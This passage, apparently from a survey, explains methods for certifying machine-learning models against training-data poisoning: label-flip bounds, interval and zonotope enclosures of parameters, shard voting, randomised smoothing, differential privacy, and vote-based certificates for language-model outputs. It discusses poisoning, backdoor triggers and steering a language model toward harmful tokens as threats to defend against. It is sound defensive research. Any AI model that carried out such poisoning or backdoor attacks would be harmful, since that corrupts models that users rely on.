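Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a condition under which the weights don't depend on the labels. Every weight equals C if, for each training record, the absolute values of Q between it and all the training records (including itself) add up to at most 1/C. This is because each training record's score is then at most 1 in absolute value, so no record lies beyond the hinge loss margin, and training gives them all the maximum weight.

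The prediction is then the sign of a sum, y₁Q(t, 1) + y₂Q(t, 2) + …. Suppose the model predicts class +1 and the five terms of the sum are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, which add up to 1.1. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so it lowers the sum by twice that term. The most damaging single flip lowers the sum to 0.1, and flipping the next largest term as well lowers it to −0.7, so changing the prediction takes at least two flips. For a larger dataset, a computer can find the worst attack by sorting the terms and flipping the largest first.

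This polynomial-time method gives certificates for CIFAR-10 that are still non-trivial when 1,000 training labels (2%) are flipped. The result has limited generality because the network trains on features that another model extracted without using the labels, and it has no non-linear units, so its output is a linear function of those features. A small C also limits how closely the model can fit its training data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remains competitive.

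With more than two classes, the difficulty depends on the property. Finding the fewest flips that change the prediction to any other class still takes only polynomial time, because only one other class has to overtake the predicted one. Forcing one chosen class is the NP-hard problem from earlier, since that class has to beat all the others at once. For this case, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds and found them to be close.

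Real networks have finite width, so their outputs differ slightly from those of the idealised model. If the narrowest layer has w units, the difference is at most a constant times (ln w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. This fraction is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, but it doesn't limit the difference for a particular network unless the constant is known. If the idealised margin is smaller than the difference, the real network may give a different answer, which could make the certificate false. A developer who knew the constant could subtract the largest possible difference from the margin. The certificate would then be sound with high probability, but the method would no longer be complete.

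### Nearest neighbours with missing values

Exact answers also take little computation for nearest-neighbour classifiers. In the missing-data setting of Karlaš and colleagues, 1,000 records with five candidates each give about 10⁶⁹⁹ possible worlds. But when there are two classes, checking whether a prediction is certain requires only the 5,000 distances between the test input and the candidates.

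For example, suppose a company predicts whether a new customer will stay or leave based on what the most similar past customer did. The table gives the possible distances between the new customer and four past ones.

| Past customer | What they did | Possible distances |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stayed | 1 or 2 |
| B | Stayed | 5 or 9 |
| C | Left | 3 or 4 |
| D | Left | 6 or 7 |

There are 16 possible worlds. The one most favourable to "leave" puts C and D as near as possible, at 3 and 6, and A and B as far away as possible, at 2 and 9. A is still the nearest, so the prediction in this world is "stay". In every other world, the customers who stayed are at least as near and those who left are at least as far away, so checking this one world is enough to show that the prediction is "stay" in all 16.

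The argument works because moving a record nearer can only help its own class, whatever happens to the other records. This doesn't hold for gradient training, where the effect of changing one record can depend on the others.

Karlaš and colleagues count how many worlds produce each prediction. For a fixed number of neighbours, the time this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of candidate values.

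### Timeouts when the weights are fixed

Exact verification can run out of time even when the training data is unaltered. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test on six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. For each classifier, the tool α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image to decide whether a slight change to the pixels could alter the classifier's answer. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%), after about 35 days of computing in total on those tasks.

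The timeout rate varied widely between classifiers. For one network design, 14.33% of the tasks timed out when image pixels could change by 2/255 of their range, but only 1.32% timed out for a version trained for changes of 8/255. The second version was less accurate on unaltered images (58% compared with 85%). Perhaps training against larger changes produces a simpler network that is easier to analyse.

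Each of these tasks concerns one pass through a network with known weights. The Iris program covers 320 visits to training records with unknown weights, but its model is far smaller.

Exact methods can also give wrong answers in practice. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, had one result that the organisers listed as incorrect or missing a counterexample, and seven of the other twelve tools had at least one. Some errors may come from bugs, but rounding is also a problem. The mathematics assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and not on another. The organisers now check every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Rounding may be a bigger problem for poisoning certificates, because the training code rounds at every step. When a margin is close to zero, a proof about the training formulas may not hold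 for the model that the code produces.

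## Enclosing every reachable set of parameters

The exact program grows large because it has variables for the adversary's choices and for every intermediate result of training. Another approach reduces computation by dropping the datasets and keeping only a set of parameters that is certain to contain every model the adversary could cause training to produce. If P holds for the whole set, it holds for the model the developer trains.

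A set Θ is a valid parameter domain if

M(D̃) is in Θ for every D̃ in T(D).

With the five labels and one flip, training can end only at 0.45, 0.60 or 0.75. The intervals [0.45, 0.75] and [0, 1] are therefore both valid parameter domains. The interval [0.5, 0.75] is not valid because it leaves out 0.45.

### From datasets to parameters

Sosnin and colleagues prove that for any objective J and any valid parameter domain Θ,

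max over D̃ in T(D) of J(M(D̃)) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ).

For every feasible dataset D̃, including the most damaging one, the model M(D̃) is in Θ, so J(M(D̃)) can't exceed the largest value of J on Θ.

The inequality holds in only one direction because Θ may contain models that no feasible dataset produces, and J may be larger on one of them. With J = −θ, the true maximum under one flip is −0.45. The domain [0.45, 0.75] gives the same value, but [0, 1] gives 0, which is too high to certify that θ stays above 0.4. An unnecessarily large Θ can therefore prevent the developer from certifying a true property, but it can't produce a false certificate. A set that is too small can produce one. For example, [0.5, 0.75] would wrongly certify that θ never drops below 0.5, although one flip can lower it to 0.45.

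The developer can also reuse the same Θ for every objective and test input, including inputs that arrive after training, but would have to solve the exact program again for each objective.

### One training step on intervals

Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds Θ alongside ordinary training. It starts with a set containing only the initial parameter values. After each training step, it computes a new set that contains every value the parameters could have reached on any feasible dataset. In the simplest version, each parameter has its own interval, so Θ is a box.

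In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) use intervals in a similar way against an adversary who may slightly alter every training record and the test input. They compare the procedure to running gradient descent on infinitely many datasets at once. Both methods draw on abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by replacing each operation on numbers with an operation on sets.

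For intervals, the replacement operations are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = the interval from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the values at an interval's two endpoints bound the output. For large matrices, Lorenz and colleagues use a faster multiplication rule based on the midpoint and radius of each interval. This rule can return intervals that are slightly too wide. For example, it gives [2.5, 8] for [1, 2] × [3, 4], whose exact product is [3, 8].

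Suppose a network has one input x, one ReLU unit and two parameters, w and v. Its output is ŷ = v × max(0, wx), and its loss is ½(ŷ − y)². Poisoning in earlier steps may have left w anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and v anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. The next record has x = 1 and y = 1. The table gives bounds on each quantity in the order training computes them, both for the unchanged record and for the case where an adversary may change x by up to 0.1.

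| Stage | Quantity | Unaltered record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Hidden value h = max(0, wx) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| Forward pass | Output ŷ = vh | 1.71 to 2.31 | 1.54 to 2.54 |
| Loss gradient | g = ŷ − y | 0.71 to 1.31 | 0.54 to 1.54 |
| Backward pass | Gradient for v, which is gh | 0.64 to 1.44 | 0.44 to 1.86 |
| Backward pass | Gradient for w, which is gvx | 1.35 to 2.75 | 0.92 to 3.56 |

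The gradient for w should also include the slope of the ReLU, but here wx is always positive, so the slope is 1. If the interval for wx included 0, the slope could be anything from 0 to 1.

These intervals happen to be exact, because raising w, v or x raises every quantity in the table. But if y is 3, the gradient for v is (vh − 3)h, and a larger h brings the first factor closer to zero while making the second larger. For the unaltered record, interval arithmetic then gives −1.42 to −0.62, which is wider than the true range of −1.16 to −0.76.

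Classifiers with several classes usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which first turns the scores into probabilities. A class has its lowest probability when its own score is lowest and all the other scores are highest. With ten classes and every score between −1 and 1, each probability lies between 0.015 and 0.45. The ten upper limits add to 4.5, although the probabilities themselves must add to 1. Sosnin and colleagues report that their interval bounds are weaker for this loss than for regression or two-class problems.

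### Combining the records in a batch

The next step is to bound the average gradient over the batch. Sosnin and colleagues do this one parameter at a time, with a separate formula for each perturbation model. They use these formulas because adding up the intervals for altered records, though sound, would let the adversary alter the whole batch.

For record i, let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lower and upper bounds on the gradient if the record is unaltered, and let L̃ᵢ and Ũᵢ be the bounds if the adversary alters it. The batch has b records, and the adversary may alter up to n of them.

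| Perturbation model | Lower bound on the average | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | (sum of the b − n smallest L) / (b − n) | (sum of the b − n largest U) / (b − n) |
| Replacement, with gradients clipped to [−κ, κ] | (sum of the b − n smallest L, minus nκ) / b | (sum of the b − n largest U, plus nκ) / b |
| Bounded changes | (sum of all L, plus the n smallest values of L̃ − L) / b | (sum of all U, plus the n largest values of Ũ − U) / b |

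For removal, the average is highest when the adversary deletes the records with the smallest gradients. For replacement, the adversary replaces those same records with ones whose gradients are as large as clipping allows. For bounded changes, the adversary keeps every record and changes the n records whose gradients it can shift the furthest.

Suppose the first training step uses a batch of four records with gradients of −0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.1. The parameters are still known exactly, so L equals U for every record. The adversary has a budget of one record, and κ is 1.

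With removal, the average lies between −0.1/3 ≈ −0.03 and 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. With replacement, it lies between (−0.1 − 1)/4 = −0.275 and (0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.45. For bounded changes, suppose the adversary can shift the last gradient by 0.2 in either direction and each of the others by 0.1. The average then lies between 0.05 and 0.15. If we ignored the budget and shifted all four gradients, the interval would be −0.025 to 0.225, two and a half times as wide.

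Let Δ_L and Δ_U be the bounds on the average gradient and α the step size. The parameter's new interval is

new lower end = old lower end − αΔ_U

new upper end = old upper end − αΔ_L.

Each operation returns an interval that contains every result the ordinary operation could give, so if the box before a step contains all the reachable parameters, the box after it does too. The first box contains the starting values, so by induction the last box is a valid parameter domain. The same argument works for momentum, Adam and other gradient-based training methods. Training can also begin from a box of starting values, so that one proof covers many random seeds.

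To certify a prediction, the developer runs the test input through the network once more, with the final intervals as its parameters.

### The five labels again

Suppose the labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, the budget is one flip, and training takes two steps of size 0.5 from θ = 0. At the start, the gradient θ − y is −1 for each 1 and 0 for the 0, so the gradients add up to −4. Flipping a 1 raises this sum by 1, and flipping the 0 lowers it by 1. The average gradient is therefore between −1 and −0.6, and the first step takes θ into [0.30, 0.50], which is the exact range.

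In the second step, the gradient lies between −0.70 and −0.50 for each 1 and between 0.30 and 0.50 for the 0. The lower ends add up to −2.5 and the upper ends to −1.5. A flip can still change the sum by 1 in either direction, so the average gradient lies between −0.70 and −0.10. The update gives

lower end = 0.30 − 0.5 × (−0.10) = 0.35

upper end = 0.50 − 0.5 × (−0.70) = 0.85.

The true range is [0.45, 0.75], so P holds, but the interval method can't certify it because the method's lower bound of 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.4. If the threshold were 0.3, the method would certify P.

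The lower end is too low because it combines two different values of θ. It subtracts a gradient calculated at θ = 0.50 from a starting point of θ = 0.30, and no model has both values at once. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of θ as a separate unknown. The problem disappears if θ appears only once. With m for the mean label, the update is

θ − 0.5(θ − m) = 0.5θ + 0.5m.

Since θ is in [0.30, 0.50] and m is in [0.6, 1.0], the right-hand side gives [0.15, 0.25] + [0.30, 0.50] = [0.45, 0.75], which is the exact range. The two formulas are equal for ordinary numbers, so the whole gap came from θ appearing twice. In a neural network, the gradient is too complicated a function of all the parameters to rearrange by hand like this.

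### Growth from step to step

The loss of precision compounds. Lorenz and colleagues show that subtracting two intervals always adds their radii, so

new radius = old radius + α × (radius of the average gradient).

The box can therefore never shrink, even when ordinary training would bring the possible models closer together. With the five labels, each step multiplies the box's radius by 1.5 and adds 0.1, while the true radius is halved and then increased by 0.1. After three steps the interval is [0.225, 1.175], which is too wide to certify even a threshold of 0.3. After 20 steps the box's radius is about 665, although the true range never extends beyond [0, 1].

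Lorenz and colleagues also identify when the bounds start to diverge, in a simplified setting with a single optimum. While the box lies entirely to one side of every possible optimum, all the gradients point towards the optima and the box moves closer. Once the box overlaps the set of optima, the gradient may have either sign. The optimum for each set of five labels is its mean, so the optima lie between 0.6 and 1.0. After two steps, the interval [0.35, 0.85] overlaps this range. The gradient in the third step could be anything from −0.65 to 0.25, so the lower end moves down and the upper end moves up.

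They conclude that taking few steps and keeping them small both help. These recommendations conflict, since smaller steps usually mean more of them. If the five-label model takes ten steps of 0.1 instead of two steps of 0.5, the computed lower end drops from 0.35 to 0.20. The true lower end drops only from 0.45 to 0.39, so most of the computed drop comes from the extra interval operations.

Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees. A large batch reduces the effect of n altered records, and the intervals grow less over fewer passes.

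### Impossible combinations

Other sources of looseness also come from combining choices that the adversary can't make together.

One source of looseness is that the formulas for the average gradient use the worst records for each parameter separately. In the subscription example, suppose the model has one parameter for each of the two towns, equal to the mean of that town's labels (1, 1 and 0), and predicts "renew" if the parameter is above 0.5. One flip can lower either parameter from 2/3 to 1/3, but not both. The smallest box containing all the reachable models also includes the point where both parameters are 1/3 and both predictions are wrong. A collective certificate computed from this box therefore guarantees 0 of 2 correct predictions, although the true worst case is 1 of 2.

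A box doesn't capture how two parameters move together, even when a single cause moves both. Suppose a model predicts slope × x + intercept, and the reachable models lie on a straight line from slope 1 and intercept 10 to slope 2 and intercept 0. At x = 10, they all predict 20. The box also contains slope 1 with intercept 0 and slope 2 with intercept 10, so its predictions at that x range from 10 to 30.

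In their test with 128 records, Sosnin and colleagues failed to certify a narrow band of inputs because they treated the model's ten parameters as independent. The interval for each parameter was already as narrow as it could validly be, since some label flip reached the lower bound and another reached the upper bound.

The adversary's budget also resets with each batch. Suppose the five-label model trains on one label at a time, in the order 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. One flip in the whole dataset can lower the final θ to 0.44 at worst. But one flip per batch lets the adversary flip every label, so the lower bound is 0.

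A budget of n per batch doesn't justify a certificate for more than n records in the whole dataset, because an adversary could put all the altered records in one batch. Sosnin and colleagues suggest a way to get a probabilistic guarantee for more than n records if the adversary can't influence or predict the order of the records. Suppose a developer randomly divides 1,000 records into ten batches of 100, and ten of the records are poisoned. The probability that any batch contains more than five of them is about 0.13%, so a certificate for five records per batch covers all ten with a probability of more than 99.8%.

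### Straight lines instead of constants

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, give an example of precision lost inside a single forward pass. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 2. One ReLU unit receives their sum and another receives their difference, and the output is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The output lies between −4 and 0, because x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ when x₂ is at least 0. Intervals bound the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 4 separately, so they give a looser range of −4 to 2.

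CROWN, a method developed for networks with fixed parameters, keeps some of this information by bounding each ReLU unit between two straight lines instead of two constants. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and on that range

max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second unit returns it unchanged. The output is then at most 1 − ½x₁ − 1½x₂, which is at most 1. This bound is halfway between the interval bound and the true maximum.

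To bound the output from above, CROWN uses a unit's upper line if the next weight is positive and its lower line if that weight is negative. During poisoned training, the interval for a weight may include both positive and negative values, so Sosnin and colleagues extended CROWN to lines whose coefficients are themselves intervals. They use this extension only for the forward pass. Plain intervals work better for the backward pass because straight-line bounds on the probabilities in the cross-entropy loss can be far looser than the constants 0 and 1.

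A linear program can apply the same idea to whole training steps. It keeps θ as one variable wherever it appears, so it finds the exact range [0.45, 0.75] for the five labels without the update being rewritten. Sosnin and colleagues get such a program by relaxing the exact program in two ways.

They let the switches take fractional values, as in the solver's dual bounds, so an adversary with a budget of one flip can half-flip two labels. They also replace each product c = ab with four linear constraints, known as a McCormick envelope. If a is between a_L and a_U and b is between b_L and b_U, the constraints are

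c ≥ a_L b + b_L a − a_L b_L and c ≥ a_U b + b_U a − a_U b_U

c ≤ a_L b + b_U a − a_L b_U and c ≤ a_U b + b_L a − a_U b_L.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5, so their true product is 0.25. If the program limits each only to between 0 and 1, the envelope allows c to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If it limits each to between 0.4 and 0.6, c must be between 0.24 and 0.26. Tight limits on the intermediate values are therefore essential, and Sosnin and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic.

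Linear programs are easier to solve than programs with products, but these are larger, because each product of a weight and a value needs its own variable for each record. For a network with two layers of 50 units, trained for ten steps on batches of 100, the number of variables rises from about 150,000 to about 5 million, if we ignore constant factors and the variables for the data.

### Exact programs for a few steps at a time

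A developer can also keep the exact constraints but apply them to one part of the training run at a time. Sosnin and colleagues divide training into windows of w steps. For each window, they start from the box at its beginning, encode the w steps exactly, and find the smallest and largest value each parameter can have at the end. These values form the box for the next window.

Within a window, θ is the same variable throughout, and the same switches mark the altered records at every step. The adversary therefore gets one budget per window instead of one per batch. Longer windows lose less information but produce programs that are harder to solve. A single window covering the whole training run gives the exact range of each parameter.

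Even then, the box discards the relations between parameters. Sosnin and colleagues propose also bounding chosen combinations of parameters, turning the box into a polytope, a shape whose flat faces can be at any angle. In the earlier example, adding bounds on 10 × slope + intercept would restore the exact prediction of 20 at x = 10. Choosing useful combinations is difficult because each one requires solving more optimisation problems.

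*MIBP-Cert*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses single-step windows. At each step, the method solves two programs per parameter, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, so a network with 1,000 parameters and 100 training steps needs 200,000 programs. The programs include the parameter update itself, so they account for the old parameter appearing both on its own and in the gradient. For the five labels, the method takes [0.30, 0.50] to exactly [0.45, 0.75]. Unlike interval arithmetic, it can also shrink a box.

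Lorenz and colleagues argue that *MIBP-Cert* therefore avoids the divergence they found in *FullCert*, and they saw none in their experiments. Their argument shows that in a convex problem every individual model moves closer to its optimum. It doesn't show that the box around all those models shrinks. Suppose a linear model with squared error has three features, each with an average square of 1, and the average product of any two is 0.9. A step of size 0.5 replaces θ₁ with

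0.5θ₁ − 0.45θ₂ − 0.45θ₃ + a constant.

Ordinary training converges from any starting point. But if each parameter can lie anywhere within r of its midpoint, the new θ₁ can lie anywhere within 0.5r + 0.45r + 0.45r = 1.4r of its new midpoint. The same is true of the other two parameters, so the box grows by at least 40% at every step, even though each step's calculation is exact. Strongly correlated features are common in real data, so a developer can't assume the boxes will stay small.

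*MIBP-Cert* can also handle feasible sets that intervals describe badly. In a health survey, for example, a respondent chooses one of several answers, and the training data has a separate 0-or-1 feature for each answer. If the response is missing, intervals let each of these features vary between 0 and 1 independently, which allows impossible responses such as choosing every answer or none. The program can require exactly one of these features to be 1. It can also express rules such as "people may have reported their mental health as one grade better than it is".

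### Zonotopes and linear regression

Linear regression sometimes needs no enclosure. If only the labels can change, each trained parameter and each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with fixed weights. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) uses this formula to find exact answers for linear models with label errors. If the adversary may change n labels by up to the same amount, the worst choice is the n labels with the largest weights. When the features are uncertain too, the weights also change, which makes the calculation harder.

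For this case, Zhu and colleagues built a system called Zorro, which encloses the parameters in zonotopes. A zonotope describes each uncertain quantity as a midpoint plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the five-label example, one flip leaves the mean label between 0.6 and 1.0, so we can write m = 0.8 + 0.2e. After one step,

θ₁ = 0.5m = 0.4 + 0.1e

and after two,

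θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.5(θ₁ − m) = 0.6 + 0.15e.

This gives the exact range [0.45, 0.75]. Every appearance of θ₁ contains the same symbol e, so the terms combine as in ordinary algebra. Symbols shared between parameters also preserve their correlations, so a zonotope can represent slope and intercept pairs that lie along a sloping line, which a box can't.

Uncertain features complicate this because they multiply the parameters. If x = 1 + 0.1e and θ = 2 + 0.2e, then θx = 2 + 0.4e + 0.02e². Each training step multiplies the symbols again, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the products with new symbols. Since e² lies between 0 and 1, they write it as ½ + ½f, where f is a new symbol. The result, 2.01 + 0.4e + 0.01f, ranges from 1.60 to 2.42, while the true range is 1.62 to 2.42. When there are too many new symbols, they merge them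 by enclosing their combined effect in a box, rotated to fit its shape better.

These approximations can bring back the divergence, and Zhu and colleagues show a real case in which the zonotope keeps growing. Their solution is to skip the individual steps and look for a fixed point, a zonotope that another training step leaves unchanged. They prove that any such zonotope contains the best-fitting model for every possible version of the data. To find one, they divide the parameters into three parts:

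- The midpoint is the ordinary regression solution for the midpoint of the data.
- The part that depends on the data's own symbols comes from a system of linear equations.
- The part made up of the new symbols is a box in the rotated coordinates, and another system of linear equations gives the lengths of its sides.

The method applies to ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters. When only labels were uncertain, it certified more predictions than an interval-based version of the dataset multiplicity method, because the intervals did not capture the correlations between parameters.

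A fixed point describes training that has fully converged, so the certificate doesn't cover a model whose training stopped early. For the five labels, the fixed point is θ = m, which ranges over [0.6, 1.0]. Two training steps can produce θ = 0.45, which is outside that range.

Zonotopes also cannot directly express a budget. The example above used a single symbol for the mean label, which was possible only because we had already worked out the effect of one flip. If each of the five labels had its own symbol, all five could change at once, and the mean could be anything from 0 to 1. Zonotopes therefore suit missing data better than poisoning with a budget.

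## Certificates from training procedures built to be certified

The methods so far take the training procedure M as given and work out how far altered data could move its result. A developer can instead replace M with a procedure that makes this easy to work out. The proof may then require only a count of votes, but it covers just the new procedure.

### Shards and votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* describes the best-known procedure of this kind. The developer splits the training data into disjoint parts, called shards, trains one model on each shard, and outputs the class that gets the most votes. Since each record is in only one shard, inserting or deleting a record changes at most one model.

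This works only if a record's shard depends on nothing but the record itself. If a developer put the first 100 records in shard 1, the next 100 in shard 2 and so on, deleting the first record would move a record across every boundary and could change every model. The method instead computes a number from each record, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and uses that number to assign the shard. The developer also sorts the records within each shard and fixes a random seed for each model, so identical shards always produce identical models.

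Let V₁ be the winner's votes and V₂ the runner-up's. An adversary who inserts or deletes k records can change at most k models. At worst, all k switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner is sure to stay ahead if

V₁ − k > V₂ + k, which means V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives any k changes. (A lead of 2k is enough if ties go to the original winner.) For example, if 25 models cast 15 votes for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 2 for "fox", the lead is 7, which is 2 × 3 + 1. Three changes can at worst make the vote 12 to 11, so "cat" still wins, but four could make it 11 to 12 and "dog" would win.

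Editing a record can affect two shards, because the new version may be assigned to a different shard. If the adversary can change only labels, the developer can assign records to shards by their features alone, so that each label change affects only one model.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the vote also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't cause a wrong prediction without poisoned training data.

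With S models, the lead can't exceed S, so no prediction can have a certificate for more than about S/2 changes. More shards raise this limit but leave each model with less training data. The table shows the effect in the experiments from *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The last column gives the number of changes under which at least half of the test images are certified correct.

| Data and adversary | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes |
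|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

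Label flips are much easier to certify because the images are trustworthy. The developer can learn features from all the images without their labels, and each model needs only its own shard's labels to learn which features go with which class. On MNIST, each of the 3,000 models trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, but their errors differ enough that the vote is right on 93% of test images.

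### Where the vote certificate is too cautious

The proof assumes that one changed record gives the adversary complete control of its shard's vote. This is usually false, since one bad photograph among a thousand will rarely let an adversary choose the model's answer to a particular input. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. With a vote of 15 to 8, it cannot certify the result against four changes, even if no four changes would alter it.

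Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this assumption for label flips by computing how many flips each model can withstand in its own shard. Under that assumption, a 4 to 1 vote among five models is certified against only one flip, because two flips could switch two models and change the result. If switching any one model takes at least six flips, changing the result takes at least 12, so the vote is certified against 11.

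This can make it better to use fewer shards. With strongly regularised, very wide networks on CIFAR-10 (regularisation penalises complicated models), ten shards gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 shards. On MNIST, 12 shards gave 356 flips, compared with 82 for 1,200. When shards are very small, one flip often controls a vote, so the new certificate is no better than the old one. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data certified more than its ensemble did. These results don't show that splitting the data is a mistake in general, because they come mostly from idealised networks of infinite width, and more shards helped when regularisation was weak.

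*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tightens the certificate by using each record to train several models, assigned by a fixed pattern. A poisoned record then affects several models, but the adversary can't choose them individually, and some may already be voting for the runner-up.

### Random noise on the labels

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the training data instead of splitting it into shards. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) start with any procedure that trains a model and predicts the class of a test input. They consider flipping each training label independently with probability q before training. The smoothed predictor outputs whichever class the procedure is more likely to predict under these random flips.

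The noise limits how much the adversary can change the prediction. With q = 0.4, a label that starts as 1 stays 1 with probability 0.6, and a label that starts as 0 becomes 1 with probability 0.4. Changing one label therefore changes the probability of any noisy dataset by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and changing r labels changes it by at most 1.5ʳ. If training on the noisy labels produces a model that predicts class 0 with probability 0.01, nine adversarial flips can raise that probability to at most 0.01 × 1.5⁹ ≈ 0.38, so class 1 is still more likely. With ten flips, the bound rises to 0.58 and no longer guarantees this.

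Rosenfeld and colleagues use a sharper bound. If p is the probability of the winning class, the smoothed prediction can't change as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

For p = 0.99 and q = 0.4, this certifies 19 flips. The paper also gives a tight bound that certifies about twice as many but takes more computation. For the same p, more noise certifies more flips (with q = 0.1, p = 0.99 certifies none), but it also corrupts more labels, which tends to lower p.

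The guarantee applies to the smoothed predictor, not to any single model trained along the way, even the one trained on the labels without noise. Rosenfeld (2020) also stresses, in the plain-language account *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, that the guarantee is that the prediction won't change, not that it is correct.

The smoothed predictor is deterministic, because each dataset has one value of p and one winning class. The certificate becomes probabilistic when the developer has to estimate p. For a neural network, this means training on many randomly relabelled datasets and counting the predictions. If 1,000 runs all predict class 1, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993. With q = 0.4, this certifies 22 flips, with a risk of up to 0.1% that the estimate is wrong. More runs would reduce the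 risk but not eliminate it. Bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the records, also gives probabilistic bounds.

Thousands of training runs per certificate would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear models fitted by least squares. Such a model's prediction depends on a weighted sum of the training labels, whose weights depend only on the features. Since the random flips are independent, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This gives a lower bound on p without sampling, so the certificate is deterministic.

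The test used photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training images. Without the defence, 23 or fewer label flips were enough to attack more than 99% of test images successfully. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed predictor was certified correct on 81.3% of test images against the same number of flips. By the formula above, certifying 23 flips at this q requires the losing class to have a probability below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. No feasible number of training runs could establish a probability that small, so the linear model makes this certificate possible as well as saving time.

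### Differential privacy as a weaker guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the probabilities of different training results. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D̃ that differ in one record and any set of models S,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D̃) is in S.

Developers usually achieve this by adding noise during training or to the finished parameters. The label noise above has the same effect against label changes, with e^ε = 1.5.

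Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use differential privacy as a defence. Changing k training records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). If clean data produces a model that violates P with probability 1%, and ε is 0.1, then changing ten records can raise this probability to at most about 2.7%. With 47 changed records, the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

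Ma and colleagues bound how far an adversary can reduce a chosen quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and one the adversary prefers. If the quantity is never negative, k changes can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. With ε = 0.1, halving the expected value takes at least seven changes.

This guarantee is weaker than the others because it assumes that the random choices made in training stay secret and it bounds only probabilities, so it doesn't prove P for the model the developer ends up with. Many practical methods satisfy only a looser version of the definition, which allows the probabilities to differ by a further small amount δ. Under that version, Ma and colleagues' bound no longer rules out reducing the cost to zero with a finite number of changes.

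A vote over many noisy training runs can turn this statistical limit into a certificate for individual predictions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows that partition aggregation can be analyzed the same way. If the adversary has altered k shards and one of the S shard models is chosen at random, the choice hits an altered shard with probability k/S, so no class's probability can change by more than k/S. The winner is therefore safe if its share of the vote leads by more than 2k/S, which is the earlier condition divided by S. The developer can compute these shares exactly by counting all S votes, whereas certifying noisy gradient training requires training many models to estimate them.

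### From single tokens to whole answers

In a language model, each token depends on the tokens before it, so Ghitu and Wicker have the shard models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the text before the next vote.

A certificate for one of these votes assumes that the earlier text is unchanged. Suppose 21 models are writing instructions for a chemistry experiment. "Add" beats "Pipette" as the first word by 11 votes to 10, and the next token then wins by 18 to 3. On its own, the second result survives seven changes. But a single change can make the first word "Pipette", and the models then vote on how to continue a different sentence, so the 18 to 3 count no longer applies.

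Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest token radius as the radius for the whole answer. An adversary whose budget is below it can't change the first token. The vote on the second token therefore starts from the same text, so the adversary can't change that token either, and the same holds for every later token.

They also want to rule out particular harmful outputs, a property they call validity. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, counts the changes needed to make a given token win. The attack that needs the fewest changes moves votes from the leader to the target until the leader is level with the second token, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on. In the earlier vote of 5 for A, 4 for B and 1 for the harmful token C, moving one vote from A to C brings A level with B. Moving one more from each then makes C win, after three changes.

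To rule out a harmful phrase, the developer feeds the models the beginning of the phrase and applies the same count to the phrase's next token.

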